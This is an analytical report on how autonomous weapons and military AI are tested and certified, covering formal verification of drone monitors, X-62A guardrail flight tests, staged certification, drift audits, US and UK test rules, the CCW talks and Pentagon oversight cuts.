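A monitor's reliability is limited by its own design, so Hobbs and colleagues ask, "who checks the checker?" The usual answer is to make the monitor simple enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets a precise specification in every case the specification covers.

Suppose a drone must not fire once its radio link has been silent for two seconds. Its firing switch has four yes-or-no inputs: operator approval, position inside the zone, the safety catch, and a report of a listed target. It also has a timer that counts the silence in tenths of a second, from 0 to 20. That makes 16 × 21 = 336 combinations, and a computer can check that the weapon cannot fire in any of those where the timer is at 20, a method called model checking. For designs with too many combinations to check this way, engineers can use software to build a logical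 proof instead.

The proof is about the design, so it holds for the real drone only if certain assumptions are true. The built switch must match the design, nothing else may be able to trigger the weapon, and an enemy must not be able to fake the link signal. Engineers can often divide such assumptions among components. If the navigation unit is guaranteed to give the drone's position to within ten metres, they can use that to prove that the monitor will keep the drone in its zone. If jamming then makes the position wrong by a kilometre, the proof is still valid, but it no longer shows that this drone will stay in its zone.

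| Claim | Can engineers prove it? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The drone stays inside its zone | Yes | Correct position, wind within limits, working motors |
| It does not fire after two seconds without a link | Yes | No other path to the trigger, no faked signal |
| It fires at most once per approval | Yes | A counter that survives a restart |
| It finds 90% of the listed vehicles | No, but trials can support it | Test vehicles that represent those in the field |
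| The vehicle it attacks is hostile | No | Who is inside, what they intend, and whether they have surrendered |

The first three claims are about the drone's position, its signals and its own actions, which engineers can write down exactly. Nobody can write an exact specification of "hostile" in terms of pixels. Even a perfect description of a vehicle's appearance would leave out the facts that make it a lawful target.

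Flight tests can show how far the assumptions behind a proof hold. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor called Guardrails on the X-62A, the experimental F-16, in September 2024. The monitor blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit, rather than switching to it suddenly. In these tests, a human pilot rather than an AI controller deliberately tried to break the limits, although the same monitor could supervise an AI.

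The zone and altitude limits held throughout the 14 tests, including one in which the pilot tried to push through a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. But the measured force on the aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The guardrails had kept the commanded force below 4 g, but the real controls responded in a more complicated way than in the simple model used for the design. Singletary and colleagues suggest a wider margin or a better model, and either would probably fix the problem.

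Fourteen successes in 14 independent trials would rule out only failure rates above 19%, at 95% confidence. Most of the confidence in Guardrails therefore has to come from the proof and from what engineers know about how an F-16 flies. A recogniser has no comparable theory behind it, so 14 successes would be much weaker evidence.

### When there is no safe fallback

A delivery robot can stop when something goes wrong, but in combat a lorry that stops may block a convoy under fire, and a drone that hovers is easy to shoot down. A ship's defensive gun has no harmless option when an object approaches fast, because firing may kill a friendly crew and holding fire may lose the ship.

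The safest fallback depends on which error the army most wants to avoid. If it considers one wrong attack as bad as 20 missed targets, an attack drone should fire only when the chance that its target is correct exceeds 20/21, or about 95%, and holding fire is a sensible fallback. If the ship's captain considers losing the ship as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the gun should fire whenever the chance that its target is hostile exceeds 50%. A monitor that always held fire when in doubt would protect friendly aircraft but put the ship at greater risk.

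An enemy can also exploit a predictable fallback. If drones return home whenever they lose GPS, a jammer can end their mission without destroying them. If they land instead, the enemy can collect them and study the software. Hobbs and colleagues warn that adding a monitor gives a system more parts that can fail and more ways to be attacked.

The release condition creates another problem. If the controller takes over again as soon as the signal returns, an enemy can switch a jammer on and off and keep the drone turning back and forth until its battery runs out. If the fallback stays in control until an operator releases it, one short burst of jamming may be enough to interrupt the mission until then.

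Designers can reduce these problems by separating the weapon's fallback from the vehicle's. A drone that loses its link could hold fire but keep flying, navigating by camera or inertial unit. The red team should attack the fallback as well as the AI. Porter and colleagues recommend measuring how quickly an adversary can find a way to exploit a system and how quickly its owners can respond. The first measurement gives an army some idea of how long a fallback will work before the enemy learns to trigger it.

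### Certifying one task at a time

Task-based certification approves a system for particular tasks rather than as a whole. A drone, for example, may be good enough to map roads long before it is good enough to choose targets. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomy compares this kind of certification to the way people gain qualifications during training, and suggests withholding approval for any task in which the system has not proved trustworthy.

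Staged fielding puts the least risky task into service first. Porter and colleagues liken it to the training of hospital doctors, who practise under supervision before they work alone. For the drone, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the drone does | Evidence for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maps roads and returns | Few navigation failures, even under jamming |
| 2 | Marks vehicles for an analyst | Finds and false alarms, checked against other intelligence |
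| 3 | Attacks a vehicle that an operator has approved | A log of what it would have attacked without approval |
| 4 | Selects and attacks within a small zone | Continued audits |

The log in the third stage can provide many trials at little risk. If the drone encounters 3,000 civilian and friendly vehicles and would have attacked none of them, we can be 95% confident that it would wrongly attack at most one in 1,000 such vehicles. This holds only if the encounters are independent and someone establishes what each vehicle was. Porter and colleagues recommend building the recording equipment into the system from the start, so that both exercises and missions can supply data.

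Unlike a trainee doctor's record, a log of imagined attacks is collected while the enemy has little reason to deceive the function, because it never fires. Once the drone starts choosing its own targets, crews may paint and cover their vehicles differently, which would make the 3,000 earlier encounters less relevant. An army should therefore treat the move to the fourth stage as a change in conditions and have a red team attack the function before the enemy does.

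### When the evidence expires

Engineers base aircraft inspection intervals on measured rates of crack growth, but they have no comparable rate for how a recogniser's errors increase over time. The five-month limit on the drone's claim is therefore a judgement rather than a calculation. The claim expires at the end of September because the fields will look different in October.

Hardware and conventional software offer something in between. Fantechi, Gori and Papini (2022), in *Runtime reliability monitoring for complex fault-tolerance policies*, propose re-estimating a system's reliability at regular intervals from its own diagnostic data. If R(t) is the current estimate of the probability of surviving to time t, the chance of failure in the next period Δ is

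[R(t) − R(t + Δ)] / R(t),

and maintenance is due when this exceeds a set threshold. The method works if engineers know how the failure rate depends on something they can measure, such as the load on a processor. They rarely know this for a recogniser, so they have to look for signs of trouble instead.

Drift detection compares what a model receives or produces in the field with what it received or produced in tests. Suppose the recogniser flagged 8% of vehicles in tests, and now flags 70 of 500, or 14%. At the test rate, the expected number is 40, with a standard deviation of about six, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. But the rise may mean either that the recogniser has become worse or that the enemy has brought up more launchers. Drift detection can also miss the most dangerous change. If a new net hides the launchers, the recogniser flags fewer vehicles, just as it would if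 the enemy had withdrawn the launchers.

Regular audits against ground truth measure the error itself. Each week, analysts could use other intelligence to confirm 30 listed vehicles that the drone flew over, and count how many it missed. A drone that misses 10% will miss seven or more of the 30 in only about 3% of weeks. If its miss rate rises to 30%, the audit has an 84% chance of finding at least seven misses in the first week. But analysts have to confirm 30 vehicles a week, including some the drone missed, and in a war a week may be too long to wait for the result.

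The amount of retesting should depend on what changed.

| Trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New recogniser software | All recognition trials, but not the proof that the drone stays in its zone |
| New camera | Recognition trials with that camera, and navigation if it uses the camera |
| Heavier payload or new motors | The flight model behind the zone proof |
| New region, season or type of vehicle | Trials in the new conditions, and the old trials too if the model is retrained |
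| New countermeasure, or a drone captured intact | Red-team trials of the recogniser and the fallback |
| Drift alarm, failed audit or wrong attack | Whatever the investigation finds to be affected |
| Frequent interventions by the monitor | The controller, and the limits in the checker |
| Expiry date | A fresh sample from the whole envelope |

For a language-model agent, a change in its memory or tools belongs on the list too.

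Until the retest is complete, the army can withdraw approval for the affected task and keep it for the others. For example, if a drone's recogniser fails an audit, the army can still use the drone to map roads.

### Two objections to envelopes

An envelope seems useless if the system can't detect when it is operating outside it. The Air Force's experimental missile recogniser, for example, reported 90% confidence in its answers on data from a new sensor, although most of them were wrong. The Department of Defense's guidebook also says that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge.

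The best reply to the objection is to choose limits that something other than the AI can measure. A clock can check the date, an altimeter the height, a light sensor the daylight, and a version record the software. These checks cover most of the envelope in the drone's claim. They do not cover smoke, nets or previously unseen types of vehicle, and jamming can make the drone's position uncertain. The objection is right about those conditions, so testers have to either include them in the trials and accept the higher error rate, or make a named person responsible for deciding whether they are present.

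Soldiers may object that narrow limits leave a weapon with little military value. If a daylight-only limit excludes half of the hours when they need the drone, weather limits exclude 30% of the rest, and the district boundary excludes 20% of what remains, they can use it for only 28% of the hours when they need it. An enemy who learns the limits will move at night and cover its vehicles, so the claim about uncovered vehicles would still be true but would no longer matter much.

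How much a narrow limit reduces a system's usefulness depends on its job. Auto GCAS only prevents ground collisions, and Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at AFRL, says that it has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the F-16 models that first carried it. A gun that defends a ship on the open sea may also need certification for only a narrow range of conditions. A drone that hunts vehicles across a whole front needs a much wider range, which an army can extend in stages by testing the drone at night and then against vehicles under nets. If the drone fails one of these tests, the army learns where its recogniser is weak.

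A commander under attack may still reasonably decide to use the drone at night, since a weapon that works half the time may be better than none. But the certificate does not support that decision, and the commander should know this before launching. The monitor can still enforce the zone and the lost-link rule, because neither depends on daylight.

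## What do present test regimes require, and what do they deliver?

American rules come close to requiring a certificate of this kind for an autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, applies to the whole department. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or stop or consult an operator. It must be robust enough to keep failures unlikely and limit the harm they do.

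The directive does not quantify "sufficient confidence", so one official could accept 29 trials without a failure, another could require 2,995, and both could argue that they had complied. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but no general threshold seems to be public.

### What an approval asserts

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before troops receive it. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Their approval means they accept the evidence for a stated use, even if no one has measured how often the weapon will attack the wrong target.

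A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The directive therefore accounts for evidence going out of date, but someone has to decide which differences are substantial. Retraining a recogniser on last week's images may change all its parameters, yet its makers could reasonably call it the same algorithm.

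Many weapons do not need this senior review. A drone that attacks only vehicles an operator has selected is semi-autonomous and exempt, but one that selects its own targets normally needs the review. A supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against a sudden missile attack is also exempt. Exempt weapons must still undergo testing. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

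The directive applies only to weapons, so a language model that recommends targets to a headquarters may fall outside it, even though its mistakes can lead to the same wrong attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap, but it would also subject much ordinary planning software to a review designed for weapons.

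### Duties and advice for testers

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), known as Manual 5000.101, sets more detailed duties. Its most useful rule requires testers to keep an independent set of examples that shares nothing with the training data and that the developers never see. This set must "be operationally representative, and allow for the potential for spurious or erroneous inputs". It must include both familiar and new cases, and it can contain synthetic data.

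The manual requires testers to evaluate the model inside the complete system, together with its operators, and to consider the consequences of its errors. Testing the model on its own is optional. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, can approve exceptions for the systems it oversees.

The binding manual on operational testing of AI has a large gap, however. It concentrates on models trained with labelled examples, such as recognisers, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error method used to train the X-62A's missile-evading agents, and generative AI includes every language model. Other test rules still cover these systems.

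The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI is advisory and sets no pass mark. The department warns that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components", and that frequent changes to a system make it even harder to generalise from particular tests. It recommends involving testers early and using mathematical proof alongside physical trials, and plans to cover generative AI in a later edition.

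Programme managers also describe progress with technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that began at NASA. At level 6, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment. At level 9, the finished system has worked in real missions. The levels help identify a programme that depends on an idea nobody has built yet, but they are a poor guide to reliability. A recogniser could reach level 9 in a desert war even if nobody had tried it in snow, and so could a system that fails on one mission in three.

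Critics also say that engineers tend to assume a technology only moves up the scale. In 2022, Alexander Lavin and colleagues proposed a version for machine learning that lets a project return to an earlier level when reviewers find a problem. This suits a model that developers keep retraining, but the level still doesn't show how often the model fails.

### Britain and the legal review of weapons

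The British counterpart is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that staff must follow, and it covers AI from planning to disposal. It implements an earlier policy that requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure".

Unlike Directive 3000.09, which is limited to weapons, JSP 936 covers AI throughout defence, including planning assistants. But its phrase "demonstrably reliable" leaves as much to judgement as the directive's "sufficient confidence", and a British official would still have to decide how many trials are enough to demonstrate reliability.

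Britain is also bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

Lawyers cannot carry out an Article 36 review of an AI weapon without test results. A weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military target is indiscriminate, and whether a drone fits that description depends partly on how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, and where. If lawyers approve the drone based on summer trials over open farmland, their conclusion may no longer hold when the army sends it over a town. Article 36 does not prescribe a test method, set an acceptable error rate or require states to publish their reviews.

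### The Geneva conference

A new treaty could in principle have added an international standard. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, has for more than ten years been the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. Its group of experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had welcomed the draft and said in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that it captured much of the group's discussion. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called the adopted version heavily watered down.

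In November, the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide what to do next. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But decisions require consensus among 128 members. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons.

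Løvold, who favours a treaty, reports that at about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions, but that by half past three delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions and restrictions. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft something, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The convention is therefore unlikely to give testers a binding standard for autonomous weapons for at least the next two years.

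### China and Russia

China and Russia have both joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds them. Neither seems to have published its reviews of AI weapons or a test manual comparable to the American one, and most of what outsiders know comes from diplomacy.

In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expect. A weapon with an off switch would apparently not meet all five conditions, even if it often hit the wrong target. Russia has argued in the talks that states must balance humanitarian concerns against their defence interests.

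Captured weapons reveal more about how they work than about how they were tested. Ukrainian experts could read which kinds of object a Russian Molniya drone would attack, but not how many trials its makers had run. China and Russia could also be testing in secret, so the lack of published information is not evidence that they skip testing. American officials who cite a race with China therefore have little public information about how much testing China does.

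### The push for speed since January 2026

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a new AI strategy in January 2026. It calls for an "AI first" military, sets new timelines and requires the department to measure how AI affects missions, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The strategy also provides for a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and aims to give users the newest AI models within 30 days of public release.

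The power to waive matters because much of the American system rests on department policy. Congress requires operational tests of major weapons by law, but the rule that developers must not see the independent test data comes from a manual, so the board could in principle set it aside.

Thirty days is short but would allow some serious testing. Eleven officers working eight hours a day and spending ten minutes on each plan could assess the 14,950 plans from 50 scenarios in a month, if the scenarios were ready before the model arrived. They would have little time left to repair faults and test again, or to run a trial with ordinary staff. They would also have to work without the manual, which does not cover language models.

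In June, President Trump told the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). His memorandum, NSPM-11, also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and urged clearer definitions rather than a full rewrite. The deadline was 3 September 2026, but no new text seems to be public, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to what the Pentagon requires.

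Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, worried that a rushed update would shorten testing. He asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce the risks to American troops and allies, and whether it had considered that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon so that a host country would close its bases or airspace to US forces (Gallego, 2026). An enemy with that aim would try to make the weapon attack the wrong target. Tests that measure only how often camouflage makes the weapon miss would not show whether an enemy could do this.

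Congress has added its own requirements. Under the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon must notify Congress when it waives the reviews in Directive 3000.09, set up a team on assessing AI models, and by June 2027 produce a common assessment framework that covers testing. The framework could arrive well over a year after the 30-day target for new models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a committee had approved further rules for fiscal 2027, but a committee vote does not make them law.

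### Fewer people to check the tests

While these rules were changing, DOT&E, the office that checks operational tests, became much smaller. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut functions he considered redundant or not required by law, which he expected to save $300 million a year.

| | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 126, of which 106 were filled | Cut to 30, then back up to 45 by September 2025 |
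| Programmes under oversight | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |
| Programmes per civilian | 2.5 | 3.8, if all 45 posts were filled |

Most of these figures come from Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, an account of a June 2026 GAO report. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* supplies the number of filled posts, but describes 173 as the size of the list before about 90 programmes left it. That is probably a misreading, because a fall from 265 to 173 would already remove 92 programmes. The ratio in the last row is rough, because the count of civilian posts includes administrative staff and leaves out military staff and contractors.

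Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, not because of the cuts. But staff told auditors that they now had more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also found that stopping work on a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months.

Two of the losses matter particularly for AI. The office closed a directorate whose work included emerging technologies, and Defense News reports gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes jamming. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but did not report a case in which this had happened.

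DOT&E oversees only a small share of fast-track programmes. The Pentagon uses the middle tier of acquisition to build prototypes and field equipment within about five years, and about 110 such programmes were active in February 2026. DOT&E had 15 of them, or about 14%, on its oversight list. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this kind of oversight.

The services still test the other 86% themselves, and Directive 3000.09 requires suitable tests of autonomous weapons whichever route they take. But these programmes lack a check by an office outside the service that wants the weapon. DOT&E staff feared that the services might use the fast track to avoid some tests required by law, and GAO asked whether Congress should make oversight of these programmes explicit. There is no public count of how many of the 110 involve AI.

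### Ten AI projects

GAO's October 2026 report looked at AI more directly. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Some of these projects identify targets automatically. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher.

GAO auditors asked about "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's policy for making its AI lawful and trustworthy. The policy rests on six tenets in a 2021 memo, including one on testing and monitoring. Six of the ten respondents had identified risks in using their project in the field, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its output after deployment. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI"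 aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction, so a project that ignores them has not necessarily broken a rule.

Some of the answers are less worrying than they look. Finding risks is one purpose of testing, so the four respondents who reported no risks may deserve more attention than the six who reported some. Some projects were at an early stage, so their teams may not yet have planned their monitoring.

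Ten projects are also too few to represent the department. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 7% to 65% of all projects. GAO cautioned against generalising from them. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it can't show how the January 2026 strategy affected testing.

The staffing figures are firmer evidence. The division responsible for Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials doubted that it would hire more. The council that was meant to resolve problems across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan for implementing the policy were unfinished. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a clear role and address the staff shortage, but had not acted on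 them by 22 October.

### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that a slow process is itself dangerous. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. Acquisition risk is the chance of buying something that doesn't work well, and operational risk includes the chance that troops go into battle without something they need.

Experience in Ukraine supports him. If a weapon is at its best for about two weeks before the enemy learns to counter it, a six-month test will certify a weapon that no longer works. While they wait, troops have to fight with older equipment and human judgement, which also make mistakes, and developers can't learn how the weapon performs in combat. An army that gets new software in ten years will probably lose to one that gets it in ten days. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development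 timelines* (2026) reports that major American programmes take more than a decade on average to deliver.

### The case for testing first

The opposing argument is strongest when troops can't see failures, such as strikes on civilian vehicles that nobody investigates. A whole fleet may then repeat the same mistake for months. Tests can warn of such mistakes, as they did before Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but the warnings help only if someone acts on them.

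Civilians in a war zone bear much of the risk of untested weapons but have no say in their use. Soldiers may accept an unproven weapon because it could save their lives, but it can fail them too if false alarms lead them to ignore it or switch it off. The Pentagon's reason for Responsible AI is that trustworthy systems will be adopted faster.

Testing does not have to slow a programme as much as Hegseth's argument suggests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared Pentagon policy with the practice of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. These companies involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use detailed digital models and keep asking users for feedback. GAO found little of this in the policies for the Pentagon's major programmes or its fast track. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, but all 13 were still open in March 2026.

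Programmes blame some of their delays on problems discovered in testing, but the tests only revealed faults that troops would otherwise have found later. Delays can also reduce the time left for testing. Officials working on the VC-25B, the next presidential aircraft, told auditors that the compressed time for testing was the programme's biggest risk.

### How much delay is worth it?

Both sides could agree on a way to compare the costs. Suppose a new weapon would save ten lives a month if it is sound, and testing it takes three months. There is a probability q that it has a serious fault, which would cost L lives before anyone noticed and withdrew it. Testing finds a share s of such faults. Delay then costs 30 lives if the weapon is sound, while testing prevents sL deaths on average if it is not. Testing first saves more lives when

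q > 30 / (30 + sL).

If the fault costs 40 lives a month, the result depends mostly on how long it stays hidden.

| Time before troops notice the fault | Fault probability above which testing first is better, if tests find every fault | The same, if tests find half |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 43% | 60% |
| Six months | 11% | 20% |

If the army would notice a fault within a month, it should usually send the weapon to the front. If a fault could stay hidden for six months, even a fairly small chance of one is a good reason to wait. The table also supports critics of slow testing, because a test that misses half of all faults justifies much less delay than one that finds them all.

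These are mostly questions of evidence. Trials and past programmes can give estimates of how often new systems have serious faults, how many of those faults tests find, and how much time testing adds. Combat records can show how quickly troops notice a fault, if someone also investigates the strikes that seemed successful. Hegseth said in January that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That may be true of some systems, but he was speaking of military AI as a whole, and the balance of risks is likely to differ between a supply-planning tool and an autonomous weapon.

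The calculation gives every death equal weight, but evidence can't show what the weights should be. If the weapon saves soldiers and its faults kill civilians, a government that gave civilian deaths half the weight of soldiers' deaths would raise the first threshold in the table from 43% to 60%, with the same test results. The law of war limits this choice because it prohibits indiscriminate attacks, however many soldiers they might save. Within those limits, officials still have to decide how much risk to accept and who should bear it.

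Officials can present a judgement about risk as if it were a finding about reliability, especially when the rule asks only for "sufficient confidence". The notices to Congress about waivers would be more useful if each gave the rate of wrong attacks officials would accept, the number of trials behind their estimate, and the tests they chose to skip.
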